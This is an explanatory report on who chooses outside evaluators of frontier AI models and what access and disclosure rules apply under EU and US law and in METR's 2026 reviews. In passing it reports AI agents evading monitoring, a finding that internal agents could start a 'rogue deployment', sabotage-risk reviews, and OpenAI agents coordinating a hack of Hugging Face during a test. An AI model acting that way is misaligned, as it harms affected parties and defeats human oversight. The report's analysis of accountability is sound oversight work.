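Uuk proposed letting expert evaluators come straight from AI developers until August 2028, because so few people can evaluate frontier models. After that, any tie in the preceding 12 months that created a conflict of interest would exclude a candidate. By comparison, he noted, the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

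### When the developer chooses the evaluator

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They expected five to 15 companies to fall under it. A developer may decline to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

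Appendix 3.5 of the chapter deals with outside evaluation. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in the words quoted by AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. There are two exceptions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025):

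- The model is at least as safe as another that has already been shown to be safe.
- The developer could not secure a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

The second exception gives developers an excuse that outsiders will find hard to check. Few organisations can do these evaluations, so a developer may honestly fail to find an evaluator, but it may also fail because it started looking too late or offered terms that no careful evaluator would accept.

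The developer selects the evaluator and does not need official approval beforehand. The evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It is unclear how much income an evaluator can earn from one developer before it becomes financially dependent. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. That work covers only evaluators engaged by developers. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop explicitly excluded experts the Commission appoints itself.

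A signatory can therefore turn down any evaluator, as long as it uses another qualified one. Anthropic's decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute would not have broken this rule if a different independent evaluator had tested the model.

Developers have less freedom after release. Measure 3.5 of the chapter (separate from Appendix 3.5) requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must also be able to read any reasoning the model writes out before answering. The exception for comparably safe models applies here too. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, so a rejected researcher can at least check the decision against those criteria.

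Measure 3.5 also protects these evaluators from retaliation. The developer may not sue them or cut off their access because they tested the model or published their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering the public. The developer has no general right to approve the report, but it can delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

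### What the developer must tell the AI Office

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, lists what the report must contain about outside evaluators. Only some of this reaches the public:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Why no outside evaluator took part | Required | Not required |
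| Why the developer chose this evaluator | Required | Not required |
| What access and resources the evaluator received | Required, from the developer or directly from the evaluator | Not required |
| Whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision to release | Required | Not required |
| The evaluator's own report | Required if available and confidentiality allows | The evaluator may publish it, within any confidentiality terms |
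| Results of the risk assessment | Required in detail | High-level summary, in some cases |
| Which evaluators the developer rejected, or which withdrew | Not required | Not required |

Signatories must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. They have to publish a summary only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, although AI Frontiers describes the summary as compulsory. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A signatory could therefore comply fully without telling the public that no outsider had tested its model.

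The last row of the table shows the most serious gap, because even the AI Office may not learn of a silent exit. A developer could engage an evaluator, refuse it the logs it requests, and replace it with a less demanding firm after it leaves. The Model Report must describe the second firm's access and explain why the developer chose that firm, but the reporting rules do not require any information about the first. The AI Office could find out by asking, but it would first need a reason to ask.

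Timing is another weakness. If the AI Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model, including any influence that outside evaluators had. It need not describe the evaluators' access or, if there were no outside evaluators, explain why. The AI Office might therefore have to wait until three weeks after the model's release to learn that the developer had a weak reason for skipping outside tests.

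### What "appropriate" access could mean

The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without fixing a level. Its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, match each of these three standards to an access level:

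| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

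Even the terms for types of access are unsettled. Hurel and colleagues allow some further training of the model at the grey-box level, while Charnock and colleagues place it at the white-box level. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree to "grey-box access" and expect different things.

The following example of AL2 uses invented numbers. A developer is about to release a model that is much better at biology than its predecessor. An evaluator wants to know how often the model will answer a dangerous question that its safeguards should make it refuse. The true rate is 2%, and the first word of each reply shows whether the model will answer.

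A model might give a dangerous answer to a request 2% of the time and refuse otherwise. With AL1, the evaluator can only ask and read the replies. If it asks 50 times, the chance that it sees only refusals and misses the problem is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With AL2, it can also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible first word, so it can find the 2% after asking once. The weakness matters because an attacker who asks 200 times has about a 98% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

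The additional information also helps. An evaluator that can read the developer's own test results may notice that the developer tested the safeguards only in English, and try other languages.

An outsider with access to those probabilities can work out a model's size and parts of its design, which is a risk for the developer. Charnock and colleagues think developers can usually manage such risks with safeguards much like those in the RUSI paper. They concede that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use at scale, and that supervising evaluators takes staff time.

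An evaluator with deep access may still not have time to use it if the launch is days away. In 2025, the British evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Since best practice is one way of meeting the definition, a developer could argue that AL1 is always enough. The AI Office has a good reply in the Code's opening principles, where signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues take this to make AL2 the normal level for a risky new model, but their reading does not bind the AI Office, and they expect the standards to change.

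### Who has signed, and what has happened so far

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta can therefore avoid the Code's rules on outside evaluators, but the Commission can still evaluate its models under Article 92.

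In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and the requests do not mean that any of them broke the law. Unsatisfactory answers could give the AI Office grounds for an evaluation.

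No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known to have begun, and no developer is known to have refused one. Because neither has to be announced, the public record is weak evidence of what has happened. The Commission also has reasons to move slowly. Access to a model's weights is of little use without staff who can analyse them, and in 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. The US government may also retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

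The AI Office may yet address the lack of a record of refusals. It plans an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 asks whether these evaluators should have the right to publish what access the developer "granted and refused". It also asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and whether that affects the conclusions.

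## American AI laws and the White House accord: who chooses the auditor and what must be published

In September 2026 California enacted a rule requiring AI auditors to report gaps in their access, but only to the company they audited. Illinois will require large developers to publish an independent audit every year from 2028, but does not expressly require the auditor to list what it could not see. A bill in Congress would require audits of the very largest companies to include such a list, and would require the list to be published. All three leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

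### SB 53 and the RAISE Act: disclosing that an outsider took part

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report must disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A system card, the technical document that developers usually publish alongside a model, can serve as the report.

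The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the disclosure about evaluators as a duty of every frontier developer. ZwillGen's narrower reading is probably right, because Illinois copied much of SB 53 and limits the duty to large developers.

SB 53 does not require a developer to use an outside evaluator. The Illinois version of the clause requires developers to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A careful developer might take "extent" to include the access it gave, but the word could equally mean how many evaluators took part or which tests they ran. A developer that refused half of an evaluator's requests could still truthfully report that an evaluator had taken part.

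Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it. Readers learn more than they do under the EU's Digital Services Act, where a platform sends its reasons for redactions only to regulators. But the duty covers only text that the developer removes from a document. If an evaluator never saw a file, its findings contain nothing about the file to redact, so the developer has no redaction to explain.

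The Attorney General enforces SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists penalties of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same core template as the California and Illinois laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that Illinois goes further than both other states by requiring an annual audit.

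### Illinois: a compulsory audit by a firm the developer chooses

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets those thresholds. Most of the terms described here come from the engrossed bill, a version printed before final passage, so the signed Act may differ in places.

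The developer makes the choice and needs no official approval. The Act sets three conditions:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

The Act has no rule on rejecting or replacing an auditor. A developer could interview several firms and hire the most accommodating, or change firms every year, without telling anyone why. By contrast, a company listed in the United States that replaces its financial auditor must disclose any recent disagreements with that auditor.

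The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer cannot withhold necessary material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These concerns justify only security protocols, such as confidentiality terms, a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises, or a ban on copying and note-taking.

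That is a sensible way to handle security concerns, but a strict protocol can hinder an audit almost as much as a refusal. An auditor who has to read 4,000 log entries without taking notes cannot reliably count how many the staff reviewed late. The Act does not require protocols to be proportionate, and it does not name anyone to settle disputes about them. It also refers only to "materials", so an auditor who wants to interview engineers or test a model would have to argue that the word covers interviews and testing.

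The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the method and "the nature of the information reviewed". It need not list what the developer withheld, although two other provisions partly make up for this.

The first is the scope of the audit, which covers compliance with the whole of section 10 of the Act, including the duty to give access. If a developer wrongly withholds something the auditor needs, it has deviated from section 10, and the auditor must describe the deviation if it is material. The Digital Services Act has a similar effect. A lawful restriction, such as a ban on notes, would not count as a deviation from section 10.

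The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". This might mean that financial auditors' rules on scope limitations apply to these audits. But the Act does not name the standards, and the familiar ones concern company accounts.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If those officials ask for the report, they are entitled only to the redacted copy. Unlike European regulators, they cannot compare that copy with the full text unless they obtain the full text some other way. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

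### A refused incident log, step by step

Suppose an Illinois developer's published safety framework promises that staff will log every case in which a model evades monitoring and review each case within a week. On 1 March 2028 the auditor asks for the log. The developer refuses, citing cybersecurity, and offers a two-page summary.

The auditor has a good case that the audit covers the log. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the log is the best evidence of whether the staff followed that framework. The developer might argue that the log is outside the audit because the audit covers section 10, whereas the duty to report serious incidents to the state is in section 15.

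The developer's better argument is that the summary makes the log unnecessary. No official would rule on this during the audit. If the auditor holds its ground and writes about the refusal, the news spreads as follows:

| Date in 2028 | Event | Who knows about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer refuses to hand over the log | The developer and the auditor |
| 1 June | The auditor delivers a report that describes the refusal | Still only the developer and the auditor |
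| By 1 July | The developer publishes the redacted report and sends it to the state | The Attorney General, the emergency agency and the public |

State officials would therefore learn of the refusal no earlier than the public, about four months after it happened. It could take longer, since the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The developer could try to redact the passage, but would have to show that this was necessary to protect, for instance, its cybersecurity. That might justify withholding the contents of the log, but almost certainly not the fact that the auditor did not see it.

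The refusal could also stay hidden. If the auditor accepted the summary, it might report only that it had reviewed "incident summaries", and readers would have to notice for themselves that the log was missing. If the auditor resigned in April, the developer could hire a second firm that would accept the summary. The second firm's report would have to list the people who worked on its audit, but nothing in the Act requires the developer or either firm to mention the first firm's involvement.

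An employee could tell the state sooner. The Act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the emergency agency or the Attorney General. The people who keep the log would probably qualify, so the Attorney General could hear of the refusal on 2 March. The Act does not mention this protection for the auditor's staff, and it lets the developer bind the auditor to confidentiality. It does not specify whether such a contract could stop an auditor from going to the Attorney General.

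The state might never learn of the incidents any other way. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Most entries in a log of near misses would not meet the definition, and the auditor may be the only outsider who asks to see them.

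The penalty for the developer is modest and uncertain. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company that has to be audited, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. The Illinois penalty clause covers failing to have the required audit but does not specifically mention denying the auditor access. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the log was not the one the Act required, and the developer could reply that an auditor had come and signed a report.

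### California's auditor registry and voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 fills the gap in the Illinois list of report contents by requiring a registered auditor to describe any matters in scope that it did not assess, and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available" to it (*AB 1405*, CalMatters' copy of the law, 2026).

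The rule applies to audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts such an audit must first join a public registry run by California's Government Operations Agency. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead, as long as their reports address the same subjects.

Under AB 1405, the auditor in the hypothetical would have to record in its report that the log was missing, but would send the report only to the developer, which already knows this. The law does not require anyone to publish the report or give it to the state. The auditor must keep it for ten years, so an investigator could find it later. The public registry will list information about the auditors, such as their certifications and methods, but not their findings.

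AB 1405 does not give auditors a right of access, and its sanctions apply to auditors. An auditor that left the log out of its report could lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, but a developer that withheld the log would face no penalty under this law.

The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not check its own earlier work or assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months afterwards. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could give a lenient report and apply to the developer the next month.

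A developer could end up publishing such a record of missing access if one firm audited its framework for both states in a single report. The firm would list the gaps to comply with California law, and the developer would have to publish the report to comply with Illinois law. Neither law requires a combined audit, and SB 53 does not require an audit.

Under SB 813, the same California agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the signed text, states that no developer has to hire one. A developer that does can pay market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings.

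SB 813 requires a designated organisation to report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, and on changes in its funding and governance that could affect its independence. The law does not require the organisation to report what access developers gave it, and it gives the organisation no right of access. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

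Developers may still want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. That evidence could help the developer even if the audit had large gaps, unless the other side found out about them and told the court.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license verification organisations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

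The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has one set of rules for large developers and a stricter one for very large developers, which would have to follow both:

| | Illinois law | Bill: large developers | Bill: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
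| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from organisations with a federal licence |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems, without delay | The same, on request and unredacted |
| Limits on access in the report | Only if they materially breach the Act | No specific duty | Required if material |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
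| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

For large developers, the bill's audit would be weaker than the Illinois one in one important respect, because the federal auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, not whether it had met its other duties under the law. The auditor would therefore not automatically have to report a refusal to hand over the log as a deviation, though it might mention the refusal when describing the information it had reviewed.

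The rules for very large developers deal with a refusal much better. If the developer in the hypothetical were very large, the verification organisation would have to describe the missing log in its report, and the Under Secretary would receive the complete report on 1 June. The organisation could also refer the refusal to the Attorney General in March, without waiting for the report. In theory, the penalty for withholding the log for the 92 days from 1 March to 1 June could reach $92 million, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order access.

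The bill would also let the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general ask for a review of a redaction that looked too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the bill allowed the redaction, and could read the unredacted report when deciding. The bill would require security protocols to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", so a blanket ban on notes would be hard to defend.

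The FRONTIER Act would give licensed organisations immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries due to their own wilful misconduct. An auditor with that protection can criticise a developer more freely, but it also has less to lose from careless work. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

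A developer could still replace a verification organisation without explanation, because the section on these organisations does not require the developer to give a reason or the departing organisation to notify the government. The Under Secretary could add such a duty by regulation, and would be more likely than an Illinois official to notice a change, because reports would arrive at least every six months.

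### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says it is already carrying out the accord.

The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator but does not specify how to conduct reviews. A signatory that chose an evaluator rather than an auditor could have a review without formal criteria. Signatories work out access and the handling of refusals with whomever they hire. Under the accord, a signatory that withheld its incident log would break no law, and no court could order it to hand the log over.

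Supporters of the accord can point out that it may bring outsiders into companies well before Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, and that Congress may never pass the FRONTIER Act. Early reviews could also show which security protocols work. But the only enforceable American duties described here are in state laws that regulate AI developers, and the administration behind the accord strongly opposes such laws, as Levi and colleagues note.

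State law may at least limit what signatories can claim about their reviews. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits start, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company refused an independent evaluator its incident log and then announced that the evaluator had fully reviewed its handling of incidents, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also avoid the risk of a penalty by not mentioning the evaluator's access.

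## METR's assessments of AI developers in 2026: silent exit, redactions and incomplete records

The White House accord leaves AI developers and their outside reviewers to negotiate access themselves. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has negotiated such terms for years and publishes detailed accounts of them. In early 2026 it assessed the use of AI inside four developers and allowed each to withdraw without the public finding out. In other work that year, it accepted terms that let a developer veto its review or remove any non-public fact from its report.

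### From informal tests to formal reviews

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and took its present name in December 2023, according to its *Updates*. Its staff had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but METR later said it had not audited either model. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, so METR had no right to disclose its findings, and nobody formally expected the findings to influence a release. METR could not train GPT-4 further to test its capabilities, and it did not have access to the version OpenAI released.

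By 2025 Anthropic was giving METR much more information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full text of a report in which it argued that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also answered written questions and arranged calls with staff.

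METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions behind the review, for example that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. To test the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though an interview with one employee is limited evidence that the answers were accurate.

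METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on how the model worded its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had not been able to question the checklist, it might have relied on a wrong answer given in good faith.

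### Redactions that only the reviewer can see

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what the company had removed from its risk report. METR used four criteria, and used them again in 2026:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company published.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
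- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

In 2025 METR accepted the redactions but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing evidence about differences between models. Anthropic then disclosed in the public version that it had shared with METR an estimate of how far it had scaled up training, but it did not publish the figure.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text and assessed all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found the labels appropriate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had cited public safety for the fifth redaction, and METR would have added operational security to the label.

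In all five cases, METR concluded that publication would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Its one reservation was that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Readers cannot check METR's judgement themselves, but it gives them a second opinion from an organisation that has read the missing text.

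METR assessed the passages that Anthropic had cut from the report, but not whether Anthropic should have published the further information it gave METR in private. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and dropped or softened several criticisms after reading the private answers. For instance, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the criticism, so readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but cannot judge it themselves.

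Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication and could veto its publication. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and disclosed that it had done so. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people who knew about the review could have asked what had happened to it if Anthropic had used its veto.

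METR hoped that later agreements would allow developers only to redact its reports, but a veto was still in place in the autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

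These reviews are weak evidence of how often developers use a veto. A vetoed review never appears, so every published one will have escaped.

### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

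The assessment covered the companies' internal use of AI, and METR did not tie it to the launch of any model. It went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
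3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Until it had approved any, it could leave the pilot silently.
4. METR wrote one public report about the industry.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft. They could comment, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but it was not asking for their approval.

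The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. They kept control of their own non-public information, and could ask METR to remove a detail or leave out the company's name. A reader might therefore learn of a weakness but not which of the four companies had it.

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies could still have redacted other material, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. METR removed several interesting details that supported its main claims and did not mark the gaps.

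Financial auditors apply a similar threshold to evidence they could not obtain, whereas METR had seen the redacted facts and could take them into account. The redactions mainly disadvantage METR's readers, because they cannot check how it reached its conclusions.

### What a silent exit hides

METR issued its private reports before the companies approved non-public facts for release. A company could therefore have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn for any reason. METR said it offered this option because its work depends on strong working relationships with AI companies.

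In its executive summary, METR names the four participants but does not say how many companies it approached or whether any left. METR has also listed Amazon among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with. There is no evidence that METR invited Amazon to the 2026 pilot or that Amazon withdrew from it, but the public would see the same four names whether Amazon had withdrawn or had never been invited.

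Silent exits could distort the findings as well as protect individual companies. Suppose six companies join, METR finds serious monitoring failures at two of them, and both leave after reading their private reports. The public report then covers only the four companies with good monitoring. Everything in it may be true, but a reader who assumes it represents the industry will be too optimistic. The summary statement on redactions would not correct this, because it covers only the participating companies.

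METR could reduce the problem of silent exit by publishing how many companies started the assessment and how many finished, without naming those that left. Readers might still work out which company left, since so few build frontier models. A listed American company, by contrast, cannot keep the loss of its auditor secret.

The case for the silent exit is that without it, nervous companies might have declined to be assessed at all. No law required them to take part, and METR had no established template to show them. METR got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous evaluations. It also conceded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

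The need for good relations also influenced what METR wrote. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons makes its assessments less useful to readers who want to know which developer is safest. In some cases METR also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, though a careful author would drop many such claims anyway.

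METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, so it lacks the usual financial reason to please a client. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it needs developers to give it access, and it has fewer alternatives than a financial auditor who offends a client, because only a handful of companies have the models it studies.

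### Three visits to OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's report on the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August.

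The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July, and the team began work at OpenAI that evening. Six questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

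OpenAI and the team had planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits because the records were incomplete. The most important records were transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, and entries from a message board the agents had used to communicate.

| Visit | Records available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts. The full set of 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
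| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and entries, with more time to study them | The transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set, for a total of about 1,300 | The records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

The team could measure the gap by comparing the message board with the transcripts. During the second visit, it drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the agents behind only three of those in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

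When the team repeated the test on the final set, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and identified the probable author of six more. The team could not have distinguished a result of 30% from one of 90% using the transcripts alone.

The gap does not look like a deliberate refusal. On 3 August the team offered to continue with the existing records, provided that it could describe their limits, or to work with a wider set. OpenAI chose the existing records because it expected the wider search to take much longer. After the team's second draft listed the missing activity as a limitation, OpenAI checked the figure, collected more transcripts and invited the team back. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. Disclosing limitations gives company auditors similar leverage over managers who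 withhold evidence.

The team still could not query the main model involved in the incident, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request more data and questioned nine researchers in some depth. According to The Decoder, METR had argued just before the inquiry that outside experts need to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

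The team also depended on OpenAI to analyse the transcripts it received, which were far too long for three people to read. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of credits that OpenAI provided free. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. The researchers caught the analysis agents making mistakes. They noticed no lies, but could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

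### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Reuters saw a contract with a similar restriction, and reported that AI developers already use such clauses with some evaluators to stop them publishing confidential information without consent.

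OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and technical details to protect its intellectual property.

The team calculated that restarts of the agents' computing environments had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity from the records, but thought this too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers have to take the lower figure on trust, although the difference is too small to change the main findings.

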